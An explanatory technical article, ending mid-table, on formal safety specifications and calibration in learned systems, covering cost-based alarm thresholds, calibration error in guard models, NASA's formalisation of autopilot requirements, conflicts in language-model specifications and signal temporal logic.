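# Formal safety specifications and hidden calibration problems in learned systems

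## What a specification, a threshold and a calibration problem are

A formal safety specification states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough for a computer to check. Each condition in it is called a constraint, and the number in a constraint, such as a top speed or a maximum error rate, is called a limit. Engineers have long written specifications for aircraft and conventional software, but seldom for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules. People who build learned systems more often rely on heuristic tuning, which means adjusting a threshold (the value at which the system changes what it does), a weight or a penalty until the tests look acceptable. Researchers in several fields have argued, separately and without a common name for the idea, that heuristic tuning leaves errors in place that an explicit constraint would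 reveal sooner.

### A worked example

Take a model that reads each request to an online service and puts out an estimated probability that answering it will lead to harm. When the estimate reaches a threshold, an alarm fires and a person looks at the case. A false alarm costs 1 unit, the person's time. A miss costs 99. If the probability of harm is p, raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × 1 on average and staying silent costs p × 99, so the alarm becomes the cheaper choice once p reaches 0.01. For any false-alarm cost F and miss cost M, the threshold that minimises expected cost is

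t = F / (F + M)

which in this case is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a slightly more general version, in which correct decisions may have costs too, and observed that standard learning algorithms implicitly decide at 0.5.

Suppose the team never wrote the two costs down. It starts with a threshold of 0.5, receives few complaints about needless alarms, and leaves the setting alone. A request with a 20 percent chance of harm now passes without an alarm, at an expected cost of 19.8, where an alarm would have had an expected cost of 0.8. A threshold t minimises expected cost only if a miss costs (1 − t)/t times as much as a false alarm, so by keeping 0.5 the team has in effect decided that the two cost the same, which probably nobody on the team believes. This is a threshold mismatch, meaning that the system acts on one threshold (0.5)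 while its safety requirement implies another (0.01). Complaints are a poor guide to the mismatch because false alarms annoy people at once, while misses turn up later, as rare incidents, or never.

Guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe before a language model's user sees it, commonly use the default threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of such models in South-East Asian languages, found that two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. It doesn't account for anyone's actual costs, so 0.1 isn't necessarily the right threshold either, but 0.5 did badly even by this neutral measure. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) instead computes the threshold for computer-security alerts from the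 two costs, with the same formula.

Now suppose the team corrects its threshold to 0.01, but the model is wrong about one class of requests. It gives them a score of 0.005, while 2 percent of them lead to harm. The alarm does not go off, although the true frequency is twice the threshold. Over 1,000 such requests, the missed harms add up to a loss of 20 × 99 = 1,980 units, whereas raising an alarm on every request would have led to a loss of 980. This time the threshold is right but the score is miscalibrated, meaning that it does not match the frequency of the event it predicts.

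Trial and error can repair this second fault. Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple statistical method, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases in the right order. He advised experimenting to find the raw score that corresponds to the true threshold. This is also tuning, but it has a stated cost to minimize, which heuristic tuning lacks.

### Calibration and its measurement

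The usual definition of calibration comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A classifier gives a prediction and a confidence, and its confidence is calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p is correct. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. In the alarm example, a harm score of 0.005 means a confidence of 0.995 in "no harm", but that prediction is right only 98 percent of the time, a gap of 0.015.

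Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number. The analyst sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference in each bin between the share correct and the average confidence, and averages the differences, weighting each by the number of predictions n in its bin:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the network's confidence.

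Guard models show the same fault. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured an ECE of 0.1384 for the widely used Qwen3Guard and 0.0875 for their own guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before its verdict and gave scores of exactly zero or one 99.8 percent of the time, so moving the threshold between those values changes almost no verdicts. When the test allowed false alarms on only 1 percent of harmless items, the guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

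Whether an ECE is low enough to be reassuring depends on the stakes, as the alarm example shows. If half of all requests receive the score 0.005 and every other score is exact, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075, far lower than either figure from Lek and colleagues. The service still loses an avoidable half unit per request. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that ECE caps the loss from acting on a miscalibrated score, on a scale where the losses assigned to the two errors add up to 1. In the example they add up to 100, so for an ECE of 0.0075 the cap is 0.75 units per request.

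Binning can also hide errors. With ten equal bins, every harm score below 0.1 lands in the same bin, so overestimates on one side of the 0.01 threshold can cancel underestimates on the other. Rossellini and colleagues also showed that in many practical cases no finite sample allows a reliable estimate of ECE. They proposed a measure of error over intervals of scores, arguing that most practical decisions depend on whether a probability exceeds some cutoff. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise tie calibration to decisions. Predictions are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who relies on them alone could gain by swapping one action for another. The alarm team could gain by raising an alarm instead of staying silent when the score is 0.005.

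### Five kinds of problem

Both cases above are calibration problems, but such problems arise from different faults that need different repairs. It helps to distinguish five faults.

An unstated limit is a number that a system's safety depends on but nobody has written down. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, describe how a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1. They suggest a rule that a valid offer must exceed a minimum price, and a monitor that checks each offer against the rule.

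Limits conflict when no system can satisfy all of them at once, or when the system at hand can't do so at any setting. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guard models on instructions to a robot. With thresholds that flagged at most 2 of 71 harmless instructions, every guard let through between 50 and 90 percent of the runs at the level where harm was hardest to detect. Thresholds that flagged 7 of the 71 cut this to between 13 and 62 percent. No threshold in that range would have let any of these guards meet a requirement of under 3 percent false alarms and under 10 percent misses. A better guard might meet it, and 71 instructions is a small sample for estimating a rate. Still, someone who had written down both limits would have known to look for another guard instead of continuing to adjust the threshold.

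An unmet limit is a clear and consistent requirement that the system violates. Average scores can hide the violation. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, LlamaGuard-3 8B had the second-highest average score for judging responses, yet it misclassified over 99 percent of the pairs in which a harmful response followed a harmless prompt. It would have exceeded almost any written limit on that error.

A limit is wrong if the system can meet it without giving people what they need. For example, a vehicle's vision component might have a limit of 1 percent on its average error rate, while pedestrians at night make up 2 percent of its inputs. The component could then fail on half of those pedestrians and still meet the limit, as long as it made no other errors.

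The fifth kind is the miscalibrated score, where the limit and the threshold are sound but the number the system compares with them is inaccurate.

### Safety properties, verification and validation

Safety properties are the simplest constraints to check. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the term to programming in 1977 for requirements of the form "this bad thing never happens". A violation occurs at an identifiable point and cannot be undone, so a finite record of the system's behaviour is enough to prove it. The concrete input or state that leads to the violation is called a counterexample. No finite record can prove a violation of a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, because the good thing might still come later. "The vehicle eventually stops" is a liveness property, but adding a time limit, as in "the vehicle stops within three seconds",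 makes it a safety property. If the vehicle has not stopped after three seconds, the requirement has been violated. Putting a number into a vague requirement can therefore make it refutable.

A single error does not refute a limit on an error rate, such as "the alarm misses at most 1 percent of harmful requests". Checking such a limit takes a sample and a statistical test.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats a shorter version that the software engineer Barry Boehm gave in 1984, in which validation checks whether one is building the right product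 and verification checks whether one is building the product right. To verify the alarm, a tester checks that it fires at every score of 0.01 or above. To validate it, someone has to ask whether a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and whether the events that the labellers marked as harm are the ones people worry about. Verification can show that a system fails to meet a limit, but it can't show that the limit is wrong, and it can't begin until the limit is stated.

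### Why learned components usually lack a specification

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined this problem through ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under the standard, engineers identify hazards, set safety goals, and refine these into requirements for each piece of software, checking each step against the one before. This process assumes that the requirements are complete. Nobody can write complete requirements for a component that recognises pedestrians, because people identify pedestrians partly from examples and have no full set of rules for doing so, which is also why developers use machine learning for the task.

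A training set might seem to fill the gap, and Salay and Czarnecki argue that it does not. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is finite and may not represent the inputs that the vehicle will meet. Nor does successful training count as verification, since fitting the examples is what the training procedure does by construction. They then estimated how many of the standard's recommended methods remain usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it:

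| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

These are the two authors' judgements about which methods apply, not measurements of how many faults each method would find. They still qualify the case for specifications, because for a neural network, whose workings people can hardly read, a specification makes nearly all the testing methods available but leaves three quarters of the verification methods unavailable.

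The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis. It treats the training examples as the learned component's specification, which will always be incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between known examples should get a response between theirs. The report recommends dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and requiring lower error rates where the harm would be worse, which would catch the problem with night-time pedestrians in the earlier example. It also suggests having several teams write requirements independently and taking good agreement among them as a sign that the requirements are valid.

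Since 2018, a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, has extended the ISO 26262 process to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers following it allocate AI-related safety requirements to the AI system itself. However, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the accepted risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. This has not been done for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, so the AI component's acceptable error rate can remain unspecified even when engineers follow the standard.

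Partial specifications are still possible. Nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, but a team can state how close a car may come to any detected object, how often a detector may miss an object, or the lowest price at which a chatbot may sell. Such constraints limit what a learned system does or how often it errs, without specifying how it recognises things.

### Three claims and an objection

The argument for explicit specifications contains three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

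One claim is that writing a specification exposes problems. A small example is in the documentation of scikit-learn, a software library for machine learning. For a credit-scoring example with error costs of 1 and 5, it cites Elkan's formula and gives the threshold as 1/5, but the formula yields 1/6. Readers can catch the error because the page gives the costs alongside the threshold. If it had given only 0.2, they would have had nothing to check it against. Testing the claim on real systems requires writing down a limit for a system already in use and seeing whether a mismatch appears.

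Another is that heuristic tuning hides problems, which is a stronger claim than that it sometimes misses them. Guo and colleagues recorded something close to this. During one stretch of training, their network's error on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while a standard measure of the quality of its probabilities got worse. A developer who watched only accuracy would have seen steady progress. Tuning against a stated calibration target would have revealed the decline, so the fault lies more in the missing target than in the tuning.

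The remaining claim is that specification exposes problems earlier than tuning would. Brooker and Desai, of Amazon Web Services, report that writing specifications in the formal language TLA+ let the company's engineers find and remove subtle bugs early in development. Their report is testimony from industrial work on conventional cloud software, and it may not carry over to learned systems. This is the hardest of the three claims to establish, because a proper test would need a record of when each method found the same fault.

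One objection to all three is that they can create false assurance. A system can satisfy every constraint in its specification and still do harm, because the constraints leave out that harm or rest on assumptions that fail in use. People who know that the system passed a formal check may then trust it more than the evidence warrants, and watch it less closely than they would watch a system that was only tuned.

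## Turning written requirements into logic

Engineers usually write requirements in English, where one sentence can have several meanings. A computer can check only one meaning at a time, so whoever translates the sentence into logic has to choose, and each choice raises a question that the original writer could leave unanswered. The claim that writing a specification exposes problems rests mainly on this process. NASA researchers documented it in detail for a requirement on an aircraft's autopilot.

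### A roll limit in four versions

The requirement, AP-003c, comes from ten challenge problems that Lockheed Martin Aeronautics created to test formal verification tools. Each problem pairs requirements in plain English with a working model of the system in Simulink, a program for designing and simulating control systems. AP-003c concerns "roll hold", an autopilot mode that keeps the aircraft banked at a fixed angle, called the reference. If the bank exceeds 30 degrees when the mode engages, the autopilot must set the reference to 30 degrees in the same direction.

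Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, translated this sentence with NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Users write each requirement in restricted English, with separate fields for the mode in which it applies, the condition that triggers it, the component, the timing and the required response. FRET then converts the requirement into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "previously" to ordinary logic. Its simulator lets users set the variables step by step and see whether the formula holds.

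The first version stayed close to the English:

If |roll| > 30 and roll hold engages, the autopilot shall immediately satisfy reference = 30 × sign(roll)

Here sign(roll) is 1 or −1, depending on the direction of the bank. In the simulator, the team saw that when the condition held for two steps in a row, the formula constrained only the first. A FRET condition of this kind takes effect only when it changes from false to true. The team wanted the response whenever the condition was true, so version 2 turned the whole sentence into an if-then statement that must hold at every step. It still treated "roll hold engages" as a plain yes-or-no variable, which hid the fact that engagement is the moment at which a mode begins. Version 3 made the mode explicit, and FRET generated a formula equivalent to this one:

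H( (hold ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬hold)) ⇒ ( |roll| > 30 ⇒ reference = 30 × sign(roll) ) )

H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and "first" is true only at the first step. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if … then". The part before the first arrow is therefore true exactly when the mode has just switched on.

The team then ran Kind2, a model checker, which searches for a sequence of inputs on which a model violates a formula. It found a two-step counterexample in less than a second. The last column below gives the reference that version 3 requires.

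| Time | Roll angle | Roll hold | Reference in the model | Reference required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | off | 3° | none |
| 0.025 | −90° | on | 0° | −30° |

No real aircraft rolls through 90 degrees that fast, but Kind2 was analysing the roll autopilot without the physics of the aircraft, so the roll angle could take any value. The useful clue was the reference of 0, which was the roll angle one step earlier. The researchers checked the Simulink diagram and found that the model stores and holds the angle from just before engagement. In version 4 they replaced "30 × sign(roll)" with "the previous roll angle", and Kind2 proved this version.

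The proof of version 4 does not show that the model meets the English requirement. Version 4 uses the number 30 only in its condition and no longer limits the reference. An aircraft banked steadily at 50 degrees would get a reference of 50, which is 20 degrees more than the English requirement permits. Version 4 describes what the model does. Mavridou and colleagues attribute the failure of version 3 to an incomplete or erroneous model, and their results list AP-003c as invalid. Someone who saw only version 4 and its proof would not know that the limit had been removed.

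Another group earlier translated the same sentence as "whenever the roll angle exceeds 30, the reference is 30". Mavridou and colleagues object that this leaves out the moment of engagement. It also leaves out banks in the negative direction, so the second step of the counterexample, where the roll angle is −90, would have satisfied this translation.

### Results for all 74 requirements

The ten problems contain 74 requirements, of which the team formalised 69. Of the other five, one was trivial, one lay outside the scope of its model, and one needed a condition lasting ten seconds, which FRET could not yet express. The remaining two were too unclear for the team to interpret, even with a domain expert's help. Kind2 could analyse 64 of the 69 formalised requirements. It could not handle the other five, which concerned the complete autopilot, because some signals there depended on each other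 in a circle within a single time step. With a time limit of two hours, Kind2 found 23 of the 64 valid and 23 invalid, and left 18 undecided.

"Invalid" means only that the requirement and the model don't match. For AP-003c the model was probably at fault, but sometimes the requirement was. In another autopilot, which steers a vehicle away from obstacles, two individually sensible requirements conflicted. FSM-002 requires the autopilot to go from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. FSM-003 requires it to go from the transition state to its nominal state when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. Kind2 proved FSM-002, but for FSM-003 it returned a case in which the pilot was in control, the system was supported and the data were good. Both requirements then apply but require different states, so no change to the model could satisfy both.

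The researchers added "and the pilot is not in control" to the condition of FSM-003, and Kind2 proved the new version. The revised requirement gives the pilot priority, as the model already did. The proof doesn't show whether the people who wrote the requirements wanted that priority; that is a question for validation.

A requirement can also come out invalid because of the checker's approximations. Kind2 cannot reason about trigonometric functions, so the team replaced each cosine with an unknown number between −1 and 1. Anything proved under this looser assumption also holds for the true cosine, but a counterexample may be spurious. One counterexample relied on the cosine of 0 being 0, when it is 1. The published totals do not break down the 23 invalid results by cause, so they do not show how many came from faulty systems.

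A "valid" result can also be uninformative. An if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a requirement whose condition never occurs holds no matter what else the system does. This is called vacuous truth. Suppose the team with the harm alarm had required the alarm to fire within a second of any score above 1.2. A service with no alarm would meet this requirement, because the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Mavridou and colleagues looked for such cases by using Kind2 to check whether the conditions could occur. They found that the autopilot model could never enter one of its modes, so a property restricted to that mode was trivially true.

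Only one of the ten problems involved a learned system, a small neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output. It came with a table of reference values, and one of its four requirements was that for 200 seconds the output must stay within 0.01 of the table's value whenever the inputs match the table's inputs. The team wrote this easily in FRET, but neither Kind2 nor a second, commercial checker returned an answer for any of the four requirements. This fits Salay and Czarnecki's estimate that most verification methods remain unusable on a neural network even with a specification. Even a proof of the table requirement would have covered only the inputs in the table, not the values between them.

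### Numbers missing from the English

AP-003c at least contained its limit, but many requirements refer to limits without giving them. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) found this when they formalised 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller in *FRETting about Requirements*. Under one of these requirements, the controller must satisfy its control objectives when there are sensor faults and it is following the pilot's commands, for example by keeping certain errors within "predefined, acceptable limits". In the first translation, "sensor faults" and "control objectives" each became a yes-or-no variable, and it was obvious that somebody still had to define them.

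The definitions came from the company's test cases and from ten months of monthly meetings with its engineers, by the end of which the 14 requirements had become 42. A sensor fault was defined as a reading that deviates from its nominal value by up to R percent, or no reading at all. The three control objectives were how long the engine takes to settle, how far it overshoots, and how large an error remains. The engineers also described a condition that the English had left out. The requirement takes effect when the gap between the expected and observed sensor values exceeds a bound E, and applies until the gap falls below another bound e.

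The requirements that Farrell and colleagues describe still leave R, E and e without values. Formalisation showed that the controller's safety depended on these numbers and where each one belonged, but it could not supply the values. This is still useful to anyone setting thresholds by trial and error, because a named parameter without a value is easy to spot, while "acceptable limits" can pass for a finished requirement.

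### Whether the faults come to light earlier

The Lockheed Martin models were complete before anyone at NASA formalised their requirements. The study is therefore evidence that formalisation exposes faults, but not that it exposes them early. Showing that would require doing the analysis before there is a system to test.

ASSERT, a tool from General Electric, checks requirements against one another without needing a model or code. *Towards Development of Complete and Conflict-Free Requirements*, by Moitra, Siu and colleagues, illustrates this with a two-channel pressure sensor. One draft requirement sets a fault flag to true when the two readings differ by 15 or more and the sensor's status is good. Another sets the flag to false when they differ by 15 or less. Both apply when the difference is exactly 15 and the status is good, so ASSERT reports a conflict and gives that case as a counterexample.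 The engineer changes "15 or more" to "more than 15". ASSERT then reports a gap, because neither requirement covers a difference above 15 when the status is bad, and the engineer has to add a third requirement. ASSERT cannot determine whether 15 is the right threshold.

The sensor example is constructed, but General Electric has also used ASSERT at full scale. On one avionics project, engineers used it to correct and refine their requirements until it found no errors in the final set of 1,002. A complete analysis took less than half an hour. Moitra and colleagues argue that this saves money because errors cost more to fix the later they are found. They do not report how many errors ASSERT caught on the project, or how many an ordinary review would have caught.

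Better evidence on timing comes from NASA in the 1990s. Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues observed in *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling* that most earlier studies had been "post hoc reconstructions" whose results came too late to affect the requirements. They ran three pilot studies on fault protection software, which detects and responds to failures on board a spacecraft. The requirements were still changing, and the team passed its findings to the people writing them.

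| Pilot study | Pages analysed | Effort in person-months | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station, general fault handling | 18 | 2 | 15, of which 3 were major |
| Space station, communications bus | 15 | 1.5 | 4 major, and some minor ones |
| Cassini, a probe to Saturn | 85 | 12 | 37 |

Many of the problems surfaced during translation, before any tool had run a check. Of the 37 on Cassini, 11 were unwritten assumptions and 10 were unusual or boundary cases that the requirements handled inadequately, such as several monitors of equal priority detecting faults at once. The later checks found fewer but subtler faults. In the bus study, several rules tested whether the system had already tried a recovery action "in the previous processing frame". But the system paused after each action to let it take effect, and intervened again only after errors in two consecutive frames, so the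 tests could never be true. Easterbrook and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would have found the more serious bus problems at that stage without formal methods. Their judgement is credible, though they were the ones trying out the method.

In the same studies, however, people found some problems before formal checks confirmed them. The one logical error on Cassini was that a request could wait forever while others with higher priority went ahead of it. The researchers first spotted it by reading the requirements closely, and the formal proof only confirmed it. On the bus requirements, a formal check showed that the conditions of every pair of rules overlapped, because the text did not fix the order in which the rules applied. Easterbrook and Callahan (1997) admit in *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications* that the independent reviewers had already asked for that order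 to be made explicit, and that a new draft had corrected the problem before the check was finished. They call their analysis "redundant before it was complete", though it might have been quicker if they had not delayed it to wait for a software release.

Easterbrook and Callahan also ran a small experiment that needed no checker. They gave one long bus requirement, full of "ands" and "ors", to four people, two of them experts in the subject, and asked each to rewrite it as a table of conditions. The four tables all had different meanings, and the version the researchers eventually settled on differed from all of them, so if that version is right, all four people misread the requirement. Comparing the tables showed exactly where the readings differed, which the researchers doubted they could have discovered from the English. Some of the benefit of formal specification may therefore come from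 having several people rewrite a sentence precisely, which a team could do without formal logic.

These studies lack a controlled comparison. Such a comparison would give two teams the same requirements and the same number of hours, ask one to formalise the requirements and the other to review them in the ordinary way, and record when each team found each fault. Easterbrook and colleagues say they attempted no detailed quantitative analysis of costs and benefits.

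Even that comparison would not quite answer the question about learned systems, where the usual alternative to a specification is tuning rather than document review, but the aerospace work offers an indirect argument. The clash between FSM-002 and FSM-003 and the conflict at a difference of 15 can both be detected from the requirements alone, before there is anything to tune. A specification can clearly reveal such conflicts and gaps earlier than tuning can. It has no such advantage for a miscalibrated score, which nobody can detect until a model produces scores.

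Formalising requirements late in development can still be worthwhile. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe writing 20 requirements in FRET for a robotic arm for grasping spent rocket stages, when the arm's development was almost complete. They built monitors from these requirements, which are programs that watch the running system and report violations. The monitors revealed bugs in the requirements that had remained after the translation into FRET.

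### Conflicts in the written principles of language models

Developers of language models also write requirements, in documents they often call model specifications or constitutions. These list principles in English, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, and developers use them in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a large-scale search for conflicts in these documents.

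The researchers started from a catalogue of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve its costs. Adding variants that lean towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer on both values from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). To measure disagreement on a scenario, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which guarantees that at least two models are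 3 or more points apart. After removing near-duplicates, they had 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement.

Models trained on a clear document should give similar answers, so disagreement suggests a gap or a conflict in the document. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against the specification that OpenAI publishes for them. Three models judged whether each answer complied: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five tested. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

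| Scenarios | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them. The researchers did find contradictions in some of these scenarios. For example, OpenAI's document tells models to assume the best intentions but also restricts harmful content. When a request could be either legitimate research or dangerous, helping violates the restriction on harmful content, and refusing violates the instruction to assume the best intentions.

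This resembles the conflict between FSM-002 and FSM-003, but the evidence is weaker. Kind2's counterexample proved that no autopilot could satisfy both requirements, whereas a compliant answer may exist here that all five models failed to find. The models come from one company and may miss the same answers. The judges also disagreed about whether answers followed the rules. Any two of them agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of answers, and their overall agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. The results depend heavily on how their votes are counted. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 percent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 percent if a single judge's objection was enough.

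The principles have no fixed meaning that a computer could evaluate, so this is not formal specification in the strict sense. The work is closer to repeating the experiment with four readers and one bus requirement hundreds of thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can use disagreements between judges to find where a document needs a clearer definition, another example or an explicit rule for an edge case.

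### Company policies translated into logic

Narrower rules can be translated entirely into logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that does this for policies such as an airline's refund rules, to check what a chatbot tells customers. In a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, a language model translates the policy document into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic and arithmetic. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of such rules can all hold at once, then helps look for contradictory rules, and a human expert can correct the result. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the answer into the same variables, and the solver determines whether it follows from the policy.

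The paper's example is a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25 percent off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. Without credits, the price is $37.50 less 40 percent, or $22.50, which the fee raises to $32.50 and tax to $35.75. With 15 credits the total is $35.34, so the senior has enough. The solver found this option and reported that the chatbot's answer was consistent with the policy but did not follow from it. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted the answer as correct.

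A policy written in SMT-LIB is formal in the strict sense, as the FRET requirements are, and anyone can reproduce the solver's deductions from it. However, language models translate the policy into SMT-LIB, and that step is not formal. If they mistranslate a rule, the solver's deductions will still follow rigorously from the mistranslated version.

Both versions of the paper report a "soundness" above 99 percent. An and colleagues define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly approves a statement, so a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. In one test of 1,689 decisions, the system wrongly approved 10 statements, for a soundness of 99.4 percent. However, it approved only 179 statements in total, so about one approval in 18 was wrong, and it accepted just 14.9 percent of the valid statements. An and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off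 and report the low acceptance rate alongside the soundness.

Because the target is written down, a reader can also use it to question one of the system's thresholds. An and colleagues aim first for a soundness of at least 99 percent and only then for accepting as many valid statements as possible. By default, the system requires all three translations to agree. When only two had to agree, soundness on this test was 99.2 percent and the system accepted 16.9 percent of valid statements, so the looser setting meets the stated aim slightly better. The stricter default may still be justified, because 14 wrong approvals are too few to be confident that the true rate is below 1 percent.

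Amazon's comparison of independent translations automates what the four readers of the bus requirement did by hand. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. Several generators each propose a formula, and a program works out how the formulas differ in meaning. This method produced the correct formula for 96.4 and 100 percent of the sentences in two strictly filtered collections. However, *NeuroSTAR* had to discard 48.43 percent of the existing benchmark examples because of ambiguities and inconsistencies to get usable test data. With real driving laws, the main obstacle was the vocabulary of basic true-or-false statements from which a formula is built.

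## Measuring how far behaviour is from a limit

A requirement in ordinary temporal logic is either true or false for a given run of a system. If an autopilot's reference may not exceed 30 degrees, a reference of 31 breaks the requirement just as a reference of 50 does. Anyone deciding whether to adjust the system, redesign it or reconsider the limit also needs to know the size of the excess. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, provides a basis for calculating it. Engineers have since also used STL to infer from a system's recorded behaviour which limits it stays within.

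### Signal temporal logic and the robustness margin

STL compares a signal, meaning a quantity that changes over time, with a number. It attaches a time interval to the words "always" and "eventually". The constraint

always[0, 20] (speed < 120)

holds if the speed stays below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds. "The vehicle stops within three seconds" becomes

eventually[0, 3] (speed ≤ 0)

which holds if the speed reaches zero at any moment in the first three seconds.

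The robustness margin is a number saying by how much a run satisfies or violates such a constraint. It is positive if the run satisfies the constraint and negative if the run violates it. For "x always stays below c", the margin is the smallest value of c − x(t) over the interval, because the worst moment decides. For "eventually", a single good moment is enough, so the margin is the largest value. Longer formulas get their margins from the margins of their parts:

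| Constraint | Robustness margin |
|---|---|
| always (x < c) | minimum over time of c − x(t) |
| eventually (x < c) | maximum over time of c − x(t) |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |

If a car's measured speed peaks at 118 mph under a 120 mph limit, its margin is 2 mph. If a car must stop within three seconds of braking but is still moving at 4 mph by then, its margin is −4 mph. A test that records only pass or fail gives the same result for a peak of 118 mph as for a peak of 80, even though the car measured at 118 actually broke the limit if its speedometer reads more than 2 mph too low.

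Each margin describes a single run, but agents built on language models can behave differently when they repeat the same task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that safety for these agents is a matter of probability.

### Mining a limit from behaviour

The engine-controller requirements that Farrell and colleagues formalised contained named limits without values. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, describe a way to get such values from a simulation. They were working with car manufacturers' models, where requirements were often as vague as "signal should eventually settle" and designers tuned the controller until the simulations looked satisfactory. Their method, requirement mining, is a loop:

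1. An engineer writes a template with the limit left unknown, such as always (speed < π).
2. A program finds the tightest value of π that all the recorded runs satisfy. A loose value would be useless, since "always below 500 mph" is true of any car.
3. Another program searches for a counterexample. It tries a pattern of throttle and brake inputs, simulates the system, calculates the margin, and changes the inputs to push the margin down until it turns negative or the search gives up.
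4. If the search succeeds, the new run joins the record and the loop returns to step 2. If the search fails, the current value of π is the mined limit.

Suppose the first recorded run peaks at 90 mph. The loop proposes 90 as the limit, the search finds a run that reaches 130, and the loop proposes 130. This continues until the search can't find a run that exceeds the latest proposed limit. Step 2 is usually quick because a run that stays below 100 also stays below 101, so the program can find the tightest limit by binary search. Step 3, called falsification, takes most of the time.

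Jin and colleagues demonstrated the loop on a model of a four-speed automatic transmission. It is a teaching example, not an industrial design, and they chose the limits of 120 mph and 4,500 rpm for illustration. Simulation showed that the model broke both. Mining then showed how far it could go:

| Quantity | Intended limit | Mined limit | Margin | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 120 mph | 155 mph | −35 mph | 29% |
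| Engine speed | 4,500 rpm | 4,858 rpm | −358 rpm | 8% |

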